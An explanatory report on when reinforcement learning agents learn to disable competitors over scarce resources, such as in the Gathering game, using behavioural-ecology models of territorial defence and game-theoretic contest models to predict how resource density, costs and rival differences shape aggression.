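# Predicting when capable learning agents will disable competitors over resources

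## What does it mean for a learning agent to disable a competitor over resources?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns to favour actions that brought more reward. When several agents learn in the same simulated world, they can interfere with each other, and some worlds let one agent disable another, leaving it unable to act. Agents sometimes learn to do this over food or territory even though the attack itself earns no reward. Animals face a similar choice when rivals want the same food, and behavioural ecology, the study of how behaviour serves survival and reproduction, has models of when fighting over food benefits an animal.

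The simplest example is a game called Gathering. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two agents on a small grid with apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears a fixed number of frames after an agent takes it. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player for a set number of frames. A hit itself gives neither player a reward or penalty, but while one player is gone, the other can take all the apples. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce.

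In this report, an attack is any action that would remove, block or damage a competitor if it succeeded. Disabling a competitor means stopping it from acting, temporarily or permanently. In the game Gathering, a beam that misses is still an attack, and the second hit disables the competitor. Instrumental aggression is an attack that earns no reward itself and benefits the attacker only by improving its access to a resource. The term does not imply anger or malice. Firing the beam in Gathering fits this definition because apples are the game's only source of reward.

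Many games with frequent attacks do not show agents disabling competitors over resources. *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulating hundreds of agents, includes a "battle" game in which two armies try to eliminate each other and a "gathering" game in which killing helps an agent monopolise food. Only the gathering game bears on scarcity. A game named Survivor, in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), is a less clear case. An agent receives a reward of 5 for food, loses 0.1 for attacking alone, and receives 1 for attacking as part of a group. With 630 agents on the map, those far from food formed groups and killed others. This is not clear evidence that crowding led to violence, because an agent with no food in sight could collect the group-attack reward whether or not a death freed any food.

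An agent's own reward rule may not fully explain its aggression either. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), a suite of multi-agent tests, some opponents had no special reward for attacking but became fairly aggressive after learning alongside agents that did.

Disabling a competitor differs from punishment, in which an agent attacks a rule-breaker and gains if the offender or others behave differently afterwards. In Gathering, the target has broken no rule, and the attacker gains from its absence. The distinction is less clear when an owner attacks thieves. *Punish the thief*, a study of how ownership evolves in animals, treats theft as disadvantageous once owners attack often enough and fights are harmful enough, but that deterrence works over evolutionary time. A learning agent can become cautious within one training run, so attacking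 it might gain the attacker apples both while it is away and after it returns.

### Policies, rewards and other learners

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. In Gathering, the agent observes an image of the squares around it and has eight actions: four steps, two rotations, firing the beam, and standing still. An attacking policy therefore combines several actions, as the agent turns, aims, hits its competitor twice and goes back to the apples.

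Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as the sum of rewards weighted by a discount factor, γ. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Leibo and colleagues used a default γ of 0.99, so an apple fifty steps away is worth about 0.61 of an apple now. With γ at 0.9, it would be worth about 0.005. An attack uses up steps immediately and brings in apples later, so a low enough γ can remove the incentive to attack.

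How does an act without a reward come to look valuable? The Gathering agents use Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the return to expect after taking action a on observation o. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Early in training the agent acts mostly at random and occasionally hits its rival twice. The second shot earns no reward (r = 0), but the next observation may show apples and no rival. If the agent has already learned to expect high reward in such situations, the term with γ raises the estimate for the shot too. With repetition, the estimates also rise for the earlier steps of aiming and then of turning towards the rival, without the agent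 ever needing a concept of a competitor.

In a multi-agent environment, the next state and each agent's reward depend on the actions of all the agents. A single controller could in principle be trained to act for all of them, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of ten agents with five actions each, which makes 9,765,625 joint actions. Independent learning avoids this problem. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of its surroundings, so a rival is in effect a moving obstacle that uses up resources such as apples.

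The drawback of treating a rival as an obstacle is that the rival is learning too. The same action in the same visible situation can earn a high reward early in training and a low one later. This problem is known as non-stationarity, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes it as worse the less agents know about each other's policies. An attack that works on a naive rival may fail once the rival has learned to dodge or shoot back. An independent learner does not foresee this change and adjusts only after it has started collecting fewer apples.

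### Taking food faster, or keeping others off it

Ecologists distinguish scramble competition, in which animals try to take a resource faster without excluding others, from contest competition, in which some animals exclude others. *Cofeeding at rich clumped food patches in free-ranging dogs* (Berghänel, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) describes both at one feeding site in Morocco. Locals put out a large pile of slaughter waste on a platform of 1.4 by 0.6 metres, with up to four small patches nearby. Single dogs nearly always monopolised the small patches. At the platform, dogs usually ate together in dense groups, and the top-ranking dogs were less aggressive in larger groups. A dog that stops to fight in a crowd loses feeding time while the others keep eating. The sample was small (eight feeding events and 17 dogs), and rank and social bonds still affected which dogs got to the platform,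 so competition there was not purely a scramble.

Fowler, Arseneau-Robar and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the contest vs. scramble dichotomy in social competition*, argue that contest and scramble competition are ends of a continuum, with a tipping point that depends on factors such as patch size, food quality and handling time. They offered wild vervet monkeys bananas and corn on platforms. In an earlier experiment with the same group, the monkeys took 6.7 seconds on average to get the banana out of a container and into their mouths, but this time it lay in the open and they took 1.7 seconds. Across 223 trials, rank had no significant effect on how much food a monkey got. But monkeys that more often met dominant competitors were more likely to start at the nearest, poorer platform, so a stronger rival can change where an animal feeds without attacking it.

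Handling time matters for Gathering because an apple there vanishes as soon as an agent collects it, leaving nothing to fight over. The Hawk-Dove game, a two-player model in which each side either escalates or gives way, describes a fight over a single item, such as a carcass or a mate, where the prize is fixed before the fight begins. In Gathering, the agents draw on a shared supply, so each apple one of them eats is an apple the other cannot have. This is depletion, and it happens without any hostility. An attack wins a period of sole access to the place where apples reappear, and its value depends on how long the rival stays away and how many apples appear in that time. The same grid can therefore produce a scramble or a contest, depending on what the agents learn.

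### Why ecology might predict what agents learn

Natural selection makes behaviour more common if it leaves more offspring, and reinforcement learning makes behaviour more common if it brings more reward. For some simple learning rules the resemblance is exact. In Cross learning, which Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, count among the most basic reinforcement learning algorithms, an agent takes action i with probability pᵢ and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. It then moves pᵢ towards 1 by that fraction of the remaining distance and shrinks the other probabilities by the same fraction. Averaged over the actions it might take, the expected change in pᵢ is

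pᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of action i and ū is the average over all actions. If attack has a probability of 0.1 and pays 0.6 while peaceful collecting pays 0.4, the average is 0.42, and the probability of attack rises by 0.018 per round in expectation. Read pᵢ as the share of a population that plays strategy i, and the formula is the replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection.

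Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, gave conditions under which a learning model of this type and a model of biological evolution have the same limit in continuous time. The original result covered only games without changing states, though later work has extended it. Real training also proceeds in finite steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, found that three models of learning and evolution that share the replicator limit can behave very differently in discrete time, even in symmetric games with two players and two actions. The analogy between learning and evolution therefore has mathematical support, but predictions based on it should be checked before they are applied to a deep neural network.

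Experiments on foraging give more direct support. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 agents in a world with two food patches that depleted as an agent fed. Under the marginal value theorem, the optimal forager leaves a patch when its current yield falls below the average for the whole environment. Like many animals, the agents stayed longer when the next patch was further away. They stayed 15.8 steps longer than optimal on average, and agents that discounted the future less came closer to the optimum. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that an agent that learns to predict its environment matches the theorem better than agents that learn from reward alone, so how well the theorem predicts behavior depends on the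 learner as well as the environment. All these agents foraged alone, however, and success at predicting when an agent leaves a patch is only weak evidence about when it will attack a rival there.

The analogy may also fail, partly because animals and agents do not optimise the same thing. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five players who each choose one of two actions and score a point for every other player who chose the opposite one. At equilibrium without learning, each player averages 2. If four of them learn while the fifth always repeats one action, the learners drift until they take that action only a third of the time, and the fifth player averages 8/3. A learner that pursues true payoffs can therefore be exploited, and in the paper's models selection favours animals whose sense of reward differs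 from fitness. An animal might thus find fighting rewarding in itself, whereas a Gathering agent has only the reward its designers specified.

Losing a fight also affects an agent's future less than an animal's. *Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway* says that an animal defending a resource loses feeding time and energy and risks injury and exposure to predators. An agent in Gathering loses only time, unless one counts the risk that the rival shoots back. A disabled agent reappears intact, and a new episode begins after 1,000 steps, whereas an animal that loses a serious fight may never breed. Agents will therefore probably accept fights that an animal with the same prospects of food would avoid.

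Copies of a single agent are another difficult case. Animals that share genes can gain from each other's success, which is one reason to tolerate relatives at a food patch. Two copies of one network share every parameter, but if each earns reward only for its own apples, nothing comparable in training favours restraint between them. Language models are also difficult because they already have habits from human text and from later training in how to behave, so they may hold back or attack for reasons that have little to do with the supply of apples.

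For these reasons, ecology seems more useful for predicting whether a change in the environment will raise or lower the rate of attack than for predicting the rate itself. Even the predicted direction can be wrong if the agents' environment lacks a risk or burden that matters to animals.

### The four variables

The comparison between animals and agents rests on four variables. The first is economic defendability, which means that a defender gains more from excluding rivals from a resource than it loses by doing so. This depends partly on the other three variables, but also on how the resource is distributed in space and how many competitors keep arriving. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* describes a theory in which defence peaks when the resource is moderately clumped, and the defender loses more by defending as intrusions increase.

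An attacker's losses include time, energy, injury and any penalty that designers attach to attacking. Leibo and colleagues use the label "conflict-cost" for removal time, which is how long a disabled competitor stays out of the environment. Removal time is a loss for the disabled player, but it is also how long the attacker benefits.

Resource density is how much of the resource becomes available per unit of space and time. In Gathering, the delay before an apple reappears controls density. Resource defence theory predicts little aggression when density is very low, because there is too little to gain, or very high, because there is enough for everyone.

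The last variable is how the competitors differ. Ecologists call an individual's ability to win a fight over a resource its resource-holding potential. For artificial agents, capability has to cover skill at the task, at attacking and at planning ahead, and these skills may have opposite effects on whether an agent disables a rival. For example, collecting apples quickly gives an agent less need to remove a slow rival, but aiming well makes the rival easier to remove.

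## When does it pay an animal to defend a resource?

Jerram Brown introduced the idea of economic defendability in 1964 to explain why bird species defend different kinds of territory. Some keep others of their kind out of a large area, some defend only the few feet around a nest, and some defend a small patch of ground where they display to mates. Brown's paper, *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, proposed that what a species defends depends on which necessities are in short supply and whether an individual gains more than it loses by defending them.

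An animal benefits from defending a resource only if others compete for it and guarding it is practical. Brandt's cormorant nests on islands and cliffs but feeds at sea, where keeping other birds off the fish would be impractical. Brown argued that even intense competition for food could not produce feeding territories there, and the cormorant defends only its nest site. A male sage grouse might be able to guard a feeding area for its young, but the grouse Brown discussed had plenty of food in the breeding season, so guarding it would have wasted time and energy. Brown described such food as physically but not economically defendable.

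Brown counted lost time, energy and opportunities, and the risk of injury, as the losses from aggression. The condition for defence can then be written as an inequality:

B_D − C_D > B_S − C_S

Here B_D is what the animal gains from the resource if it defends it, and C_D is everything it loses by doing so. B_S and C_S are the gains and losses if it scrambles for the same resource alongside its rivals. Defense therefore has to bring a larger net gain than scrambling, not just a positive one. Suppose a bird gets 10 units of food from a territory and loses 4 defending it, for a net gain of 6. If it could get 8 units from shared flowers and lose 1, for a net gain of 7, it would do better to stop defending.

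The relevant gains and losses are those of the individual animal. Brown rejected the theory that territories evolved to limit population size, because a gene that benefited every member of a population equally would not become more common in it. Defence can therefore evolve even if it leaves the group worse off.

Some animal aggression has little to do with how much food the attacker gets. When outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar, give bay-breasted warblers more than enough to eat, the birds may still compete for space. Brown suggested that aggressive birds could leave more offspring than others simply by keeping the others from breeding. A learning agent rewarded only for its own apples gains nothing just from making others do worse, so aggression among well-fed animals is a poor guide to what such an agent will do when apples are plentiful.

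### The sunbird's energy budget

Brown did not quantify the theory, but Frank Gill and Larry Wolf did in 1975 for the golden-winged sunbird, a nectar-feeding bird of the Kenyan highlands. Gill called Brown's papers "seminal" in an interview with Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*. Energy is a good common unit for measuring what a sunbird gains and loses by defending a resource, because the bird can starve if it goes a day without feeding.

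Course notes from the College of the Holy Cross, *Modeling Resource Competition*, set out the calculation for a sunbird, which uses about 0.4 kilocalories an hour sitting, 1.0 foraging and 3.0 chasing intruders. It needs about 13 kilocalories a day, including the energy it uses while asleep at night. It spends about 1.5 seconds on each flower, and each microlitre of nectar provides 0.0007 kilocalories. If the average flower holds V microlitres, the bird must forage for 7.74/V hours a day.

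A territory helps because nectar builds up in flowers that other birds cannot visit. Suppose that defence raises the average from 2 microlitres per flower to 3. The bird's foraging time falls from 3.87 hours a day to 2.58, so it can sit for about 1.3 hours more. Each hour of sitting instead of foraging saves 0.6 kilocalories, so the territory saves 0.78 kilocalories a day. Chasing uses 2.6 kilocalories an hour more than sitting, so the bird breaks even if it spends 0.78/2.6 = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, a day on defence. Gill and Wolf found that a sunbird could expect to spend about 17 minutes a day on it.

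The same arithmetic works for any pair of nectar levels. If V_u is the average in undefended flowers and V_d the average on the territory, the most time that the bird can afford to spend chasing is

T_max ≈ 107 × (1/V_u − 1/V_d) minutes a day

| Nectar per flower, undefended (µl) | Nectar per flower, defended (µl) | Foraging time saved (hours a day) | Break-even chasing time (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
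| 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 54 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.9 | 27 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 9 |

Raising the nectar per flower from 1 microlitre to 2 offsets almost an hour of chasing, but raising it from 4 to 6 offsets only nine minutes, about half the time the birds used. According to the formula, once undefended flowers hold more than about 6.3 microlitres, 17 minutes of chasing would not be worthwhile even if the territory's nectar were unlimited, because the bird already needs so little time to feed.

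The close match between 17 and 18 minutes is limited evidence for the model because Gill and Wolf did not measure the birds' metabolism. They took the resting rate from a closely related species and the energy used in flight from equations for other birds. If chasing used 10% more energy than they assumed, the break-even point would drop to 16 minutes and the birds would lose energy by defending the territory. The nectar comparison is also uncertain because, as Gill and Wolf acknowledged, the defended flowers may have been better to begin with. Stronger evidence is that sunbirds stopped defending flowers when nectar was abundant, which the model predicts but a simple "more food, more fighting" rule does not.

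### Two thresholds, or a dome

The sunbird calculation explains why defence stops when food is abundant. Food can also be too scarce for defence to be worthwhile. A sunbird has about ten waking hours, so if flowers hold less than about 0.77 microlitres of nectar, it cannot meet its needs even by foraging all day. A territory that stays below this level is useless, however little effort it takes to defend.

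A simple model combines the two limits. Suppose an animal needs E units of energy a day, plus another T if it defends a site. The site produces P units a day. The animal gets a fraction s of P if it shares the site and a larger fraction d if it defends it.

- Sharing is enough once sP reaches E, so the animal has no need to defend when P is above E/s.
- The territory supports its owner only if dP is at least E + T, so defence fails when P is below (E + T)/d.

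With E = 12, T = 1, s = 1/4 and d = 4/5, the animal should defend a site that produces between about 16 and 48 units a day. Such a range exists only if d/s is greater than 1 + T/E, so an animal that cannot keep most intruders out, or that must put a lot into doing so, may not have one.

The upper threshold in this model depends on the animal having had enough of the resource. A learning agent that earns a reward for every apple never has enough, so any upper threshold for it would have to come from the limit on how fast it can collect apples.

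In *Threshold model of feeding territoriality*, Carpenter and MacMillen (1975; published in *Science* in 1976) tested the thresholds on Hawaiian honeycreepers, which also feed on nectar. They compared the energy that flowers produced over 24 hours with the energy budgets of territorial and non-territorial birds. The results supported the model, and nectar production affected whether birds set up territories more than pressure from intruders or how the flowers were spread out. This is a reason to look at resource density first, though the ranking comes from a single kind of bird and could differ where food is more clumped or rivals are more numerous.

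In the original threshold model, an animal defends at full strength between the thresholds and not at all outside them. But a strong animal can exclude rivals with little effort, so it may start defending at a food level where defense would not be worthwhile for a weaker one. Across a group, these differences would turn the sharp individual thresholds into a dome-shaped curve, with aggression rising gradually as food increases from very low levels, peaking at intermediate levels and falling as food becomes superabundant.

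### Tests of the dome

Testing for a dome requires a wide range of food levels. An experiment with only two or three levels could show aggression rising, falling or staying the same, depending on which levels it used. Toobaie and Grant, in *Effect of food abundance on aggressiveness and territory size*, note that many studies have found aggression falling as food increases, fewer have found it rising, and very few have found both.

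Toobaie and Grant's own experiment used juvenile rainbow trout in artificial stream channels (1.92 by 0.77 metres). Each channel held 12 fish, and an automatic feeder dropped food in at the upstream end for 12 hours a day. The six daily rations ranged from 0.62% to 20% of the fish's body weight, each about double the one before. They ran five trials at each ration, each lasting a week. On the last day of each trial, they watched every fish for 15 minutes and counted its charges, chases and nips.

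Aggression peaked at an intermediate food level. The fish in a channel made an average of 130 aggressive acts per 15 minutes of observation at the 5% ration, but only about 45 at the lowest ration and at the two highest. The share of fish that attacked at all followed the same pattern, rising from about 40% at the extremes to between 60% and 70% in the middle. However, the curve fitted to food level accounted for only 43% of the variation in the number of aggressive acts between trials.

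The all-or-none version of the model did worse. Some trout defended territories at every food level, although in two of the five trials at the lowest ration the dominant fish made no attacks during observation. At the two highest rations the fish were full and left food uneaten, so the falling side of this dome probably reflects satiation. Toobaie and Grant chose 5% because it is about the most food that young trout and salmon typically encounter in the wild. Wild trout may therefore rarely reach the falling side, and within the range of food they usually encounter, more food would mean more aggression.

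Toobaie and Grant also could not rule out that the fish attacked more often as food increased simply because they entered one another's territories more often. The number of attacks could then rise even if each owner was no more likely to attack a given intruder. The same ambiguity affects any count of attacks between learning agents, since agents that meet more often have more chances to attack.

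Toobaie and Grant knew of only two other studies that had found a dome, both on young cichlids, a family of freshwater fish. *Influence of food abundance on competitive aggression in juvenile convict cichlids* (Grant, Girard and colleagues, 2002) tested fish competing over short-lived patches of food, and an earlier study by Wyman and Hotaling tested two other species. Both studies also used a broad range of food levels. Together with Toobaie and Grant's own study, they are encouraging support for the dome, but three studies of young fish are limited evidence for a general rule.

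Field results are harder to interpret. Pereira and Bessa (2022) compared two populations of Congo tilapia, another cichlid. One lived at high density and received large amounts of food from people. The two were equally aggressive, except that offering food provoked aggression in the population that people did not normally feed. If aggression peaks at intermediate food levels, the populations could have been equally aggressive because they were on opposite sides of the peak. But Pereira and Bessa suggested that the crowded fish may have become used to one another, and a comparison of two sites cannot separate these explanations.

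An owner can also respond to richer food by defending a smaller area. Kodric-Brown and Brown (1978), in *Influence of Economics, Interspecific Competition, and Sexual Dimorphism on Territoriality*, found that the territories of migrating rufous hummingbirds varied 100-fold in area but only 5-fold in the number of flowers. The birds seem to have adjusted the area to hold a workable number of flowers. The trout adjusted much less. Their territories shrank by 51% as food increased 32-fold, or about 13% for each doubling. Keeping the amount of food in a territory constant would have required halving its area with each doubling.

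Eberhard and Ewald (1994) described the findings on territory size, food and intruders in nectar-feeding birds as seemingly inconsistent. In one experiment, rufous hummingbirds expanded their territories when researchers reduced the density of flowers, but spent the same amount of time on defence. A researcher who measured only defence time would have missed this response. In experiments on two reef fishes, territories shrank when competitors became more abundant but did not change size when food did.

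### Clumping, predictability and the number of rivals

The same amount of food can be easy or hard to defend depending on how it is distributed. *Effects of the temporal predictability and spatial clumping of food* (Goldberg, Grant and Lefebvre, 2001) lists five factors that affect defence, besides the number of competitors: how abundant the resource is, how clumped it is in space and in time, and how predictable it is in space and in time. James Grant's 1993 review, *Whether or not to defend?*, is one of the main sources for this list.

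Food is easier to defend when it is clumped in space, because the owner has less ground to cover, but harder to defend when it is clumped in time. If all the food arrives at once, an animal that chases one rival leaves the others free to eat, whereas food that arrives piece by piece gives a dominant animal time to chase rivals between pieces. Predictable food is more worth defending because an animal that drives rivals away today benefits again tomorrow only if the food comes back.

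Goldberg and colleagues tested the effects of clumping in space and predictability in time in a single experiment on wild Zenaida doves in Barbados. On most of the island these doves hold territories all year, but at a harbour where grain spills during loading they feed in flocks of up to 120 with little aggression. The researchers put out 40 millilitres of seed at six sites there, either in a square 8 centimetres across or over an area 6 metres by 6. The seed appeared either at 2 p.m. every day for two weeks or at haphazard hours on 14 days out of 24. Every site received all four combinations, and the amount of seed never changed, so differences in aggression could not come from differences in abundance.

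The doves were most aggressive when the food was both clumped and predictable. Predictable feeding times produced a statistically significant rise in aggression at the small patches but made almost no difference at the large ones, and clumping produced a significant rise only when the feeding times were predictable. Goldberg and colleagues concluded that doves would not or could not defend a short-lived patch of 36 square metres, however regularly it appeared. Adding up separate effects of clumping and predictability would therefore have failed to predict the doves' aggression, although each effect went in the direction that theory predicts.

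The effect of predictability has two possible explanations. Individual doves may have learned that the patch would return and fought to control it, or the more aggressive doves may have been drawn to the predictable patches. The researchers could not tell which happened because they did not mark the harbour birds, as few marked birds had turned up again in earlier work. Only the first explanation would have a close counterpart among learning agents that cannot choose which environment to enter.

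The number of rivals affects both sides of Brown's inequality. More rivals would take more of the food if the owner shared it, but they also take more effort to keep out. Suppose that the owner and n rivals would each take an equal share of a patch, and that keeping out each rival uses up the equivalent of 5% of the patch's value. Defence then saves the owner n/(n + 1) of the patch and uses up the equivalent of 0.05n. The net gain is 45% of the patch with one rival, 60% with three or four, 45% with nine, and zero with nineteen. Defence is most worthwhile at an intermediate number of rivals because the share saved levels off while the effort keeps growing.

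The doves behaved roughly in this way at patches that were clumped and predictable. Aggression rose until about five other doves were within 5 metres, then fell. It rose again slightly when there were more than about twelve, which the theory does not predict. Goldberg and colleagues suspected that dominant birds first tried to hold the whole patch and gave up as the crowd grew, and that in very dense crowds doves fought for food without trying to hold the patch. But the researchers did not control the number of competitors, and fewer doves gathered at small patches than at large ones, so the birds' aggression may have affected how many rivals they faced.

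In an experiment on pygmy sunfish, reported in *Population density, resource patterning and territoriality* (1981), males set up territories at every population density when prey appeared predictably in a central clump. When prey were scattered at random, males held territories only at intermediate density and swam freely at low and high densities. Food that is easy enough to guard may thus be worth defending against few rivals or many, while whether scattered food is worth defending can depend on the number of rivals.

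### Which costs turn out to be large?

The sunbird model includes only energy, but Brown also listed other losses. Ord (2021), in *Costs of territoriality*, combined a meta-analysis of many kinds of animals with a long-term field study of male lizards. In the meta-analysis, the time needed to maintain a territory was a large cost, while the effects of energy use and stress on territory holders were largely negligible. Costs seemed to be highest for animals that defended access to mates and lowest for those that defended food. The lizard study indicated that larger territories added to the costs.

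The sunbird is consistent with these results. Chasing took only 5% to 8% of the birds' daily energy, and they could spare the time because they sat still for six or seven hours a day. How much an animal loses by spending time on defence depends on what else it could do with that time. The dogs at the crowded platform in Morocco could lose food by fighting, whereas an animal waiting for food to return may lose almost nothing. Likewise, an agent in Gathering gives up few apples by firing its beam while it waits for them to reappear.

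Ord may have found low costs for food defenders partly because of which animals defend food. If animals give up territories when the costs of defence become too high, studies of the remaining owners will mostly record cases in which the costs were bearable. A low average cost among owners therefore does not mean that an animal that is not defending would also face low costs if it started.

The biggest gap Ord identified was in the evidence on the harm from greater exposure to predators. The risk of injury is also hard to estimate, because the danger of a chase depends on whether the intruder flees or fights back. Brown's inequality takes that response as given, whereas game theory treats it as a choice.

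## How do rivals' choices and differences in strength change the decision?

In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price modelled fights in which each animal's best choice depends on what its rival does, and their work led to the Hawk-Dove game.

In the game, two animals compete for a single item. A Hawk escalates until it wins or is injured. A Dove displays, and retreats if the other animal escalates. V is the value of the item and C is the harm from an injury, both measured in expected offspring. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. When two Doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the item without a fight.

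| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Payoff to a Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If a share p of the population plays Hawk, the average payoffs are

Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

The Hawk's payoff minus the Dove's is (V − pC)/2. If V is greater than C, this is positive for every value of p, so Hawks take over. If C is greater than V, Hawks do better than Doves when p is below V/C and worse when p is above it, so the population settles at p = V/C.

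Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* uses V = 2 and C = 10, which give a stable share of 20% Hawks. At that share, a Hawk averages 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, and a Dove averages 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the share of Hawks rose to 30%, Hawks would average 0.2 and Doves 0.7, so Hawks would become rarer again. Everyone would do better in an all-Dove population, where the average is 1, but a single Hawk there would get 2 from every meeting.

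The mixture at V/C is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once a population has adopted it, no rare alternative can do better. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, point out that some animals may always escalate while others never do, or every animal may escalate in a fraction V/C of its meetings.

A learning agent that cannot be injured has a C close to zero, so the game would predict constant escalation. But a fight also takes time, and Maynard Smith had analysed that loss separately in a game called the war of attrition. Both animals display until one gives up, and both lose the time they spend. The stable strategy is to give up at random, with a constant chance per unit of time, rather than after a fixed wait. An animal using it is willing to lose V on average, but because the contest ends when the less persistent animal leaves, each loses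 only V/2 on average. Each also wins half the time, which is worth V/2, so the average net gain is zero. Evenly matched rivals can thus lose the whole value of a resource between them without injuring each other.

### Differences that both sides can see

Real rivals are rarely identical. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished differences in fighting ability (which they called resource-holding potential), differences in how much each animal would gain by winning, and differences that affect neither, such as which animal arrived first. Any of these differences can settle a dispute without a fight if both animals can see it.

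Suppose that the stronger animal wins a fight with probability x and always escalates. If the weaker animal fights, it can expect (1 − x)V − xC, and if it retreats it gets nothing. Retreat is therefore better when

C/V > (1 − x)/x

Between equals, x is 0.5, so retreat is better only when the harm from injury, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V. If the stronger animal wins 80% of fights, the weaker one should retreat when C exceeds a quarter of V. A visible difference in strength can therefore prevent fights over prizes that equal rivals would always fight for.

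The prize may also be worth more to one side. A territory's owner may have built a nest there and learned its borders, so it loses more by leaving than an intruder does. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that in a war of attrition, a rule that the animal with more to gain persists and the other gives way can spread through a population that previously ignored the difference. The reverse rule would also be stable once everyone followed it, but they called it "paradoxical" and thought it unlikely in nature because it could not spread from the same starting point.

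Rivals can also discover a difference in strength during a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker gave an example like a butting match between two rams, with a prize worth 10. Losing the first round costs 1, and the loss doubles with each further round. Before the match, neither animal knows whether it is the stronger one. The more reliably strength decides each round, the sooner the loser should give up:

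| Chance that the stronger animal wins a round | Stable strategy |
|---|---|
| 95% to 100% | Retreat after losing the first round |
| 85% to 90% | Retreat after losing the second round |
| 70% to 80% | Retreat after losing the third round |
| 50% (equal rivals) | 28% retreat after losing the first round, 72% after losing the fourth |

An animal that loses four rounds in a row has lost a total of 15, which is more than the prize is worth. In evenly matched contests, losing a round gives it no reason to expect to lose the next.

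Mistaken estimates can cause fights too. In another of Maynard Smith and Parker's models, animals are either large or small, large ones always beat small ones, and each animal misjudges its rival's relative size a third of the time. The stable strategy is to escalate against a rival that looks smaller and retreat from one that looks larger. If the harm from an injury is somewhat less than the value of the prize, animals should also escalate against a rival that looks equal. A third of the meetings between a large and a small animal would then end in a fight that the small one is certain to lose and that accurate estimates would have prevented.

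Whether the animals can read the cue matters even more than whether it predicts who would win. If two rams can accurately compare their horns, horn length could settle their dispute even if it were a poor guide to strength. When a new ram joins a group of Dall sheep, horn size partly determines its rank, and only rams of about equal size fight physically. Visible cues also create an incentive to bluff, for example with a mane that makes an animal look bigger. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, undetectable bluffs spread, but the ability to see through a bluff can then spread too if injuries are not too serious.

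Learning agents may have no visible cue like this. The image a Gathering agent receives shows where its rival is but not how well the rival aims, so a weaker agent would have to learn from its losses that it is weaker.

### Do animals compare themselves with their rivals?

Judging a rival's strength would seem most useful in species with dangerous fights. Biologists distinguish mutual assessment, in which an animal compares its rival's strength with its own and leaves if it seems weaker, from self-assessment, in which it continues until it reaches its own limit. A self-assessing loser always suffers up to that limit, even against an opponent it could not have beaten.

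Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, expected to find mutual assessment in species with more harmful fights. Their meta-analysis of 36 species instead found that these species, such as those that fight with weapons, consistently relied on self-assessment. Species with less harmful fights followed no consistent pattern. The researchers had to estimate the harm from how animals fight, because few studies measure the lifetime effects of losing. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that danger alone will make animals good at avoiding hopeless fights.

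Self-assessment is also easily mistaken for mutual assessment, because both can make contests between mismatched rivals short. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, a study of pigs, explains that under self-assessment a weak animal soon reaches its limit against any opponent. Researchers used to treat these short contests as evidence that the weaker animal had recognised its disadvantage. Contests between equals can help to separate the two explanations. According to *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics*, self-assessment predicts that two strong animals will fight for longer than two weak ones, while mutual assessment predicts no such difference.

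The distinction also applies to trained agents. An agent that stops shooting after several misses may have recognised a better opponent, or may have learned to stop after that many misses against anyone. Changing the opponent's skill while keeping the number of misses the same would help show which explanation is right.

### Why owners usually win

Ownership can settle a dispute even when the owner is no stronger than the intruder and values the resource no more. Biologists call the rule "escalate as owner, retreat as intruder" the Bourgeois strategy. In the earlier example with V = 2 and C = 10, if each animal is the owner in half of its meetings, an animal in a Bourgeois population gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, so it averages 1 and never fights. An animal that also escalated as an intruder would lose an average of 4 in each of those fights, lowering its overall average to −1.

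Maynard Smith and Parker describe two experiments that fit this rule. Male swallowtail butterflies hold hilltops where females come to mate, and a newcomer normally leaves when the occupant challenges it. The biologist Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks. When both were released there on the same day, they fought a long and damaging contest, presumably because each behaved as the owner. In the other experiment, Hans Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. The second male then avoided conflict with the first. When the same males later met over another female with their roles reversed, the male that had watched before kept her, so a difference in strength could not explain both outcomes.

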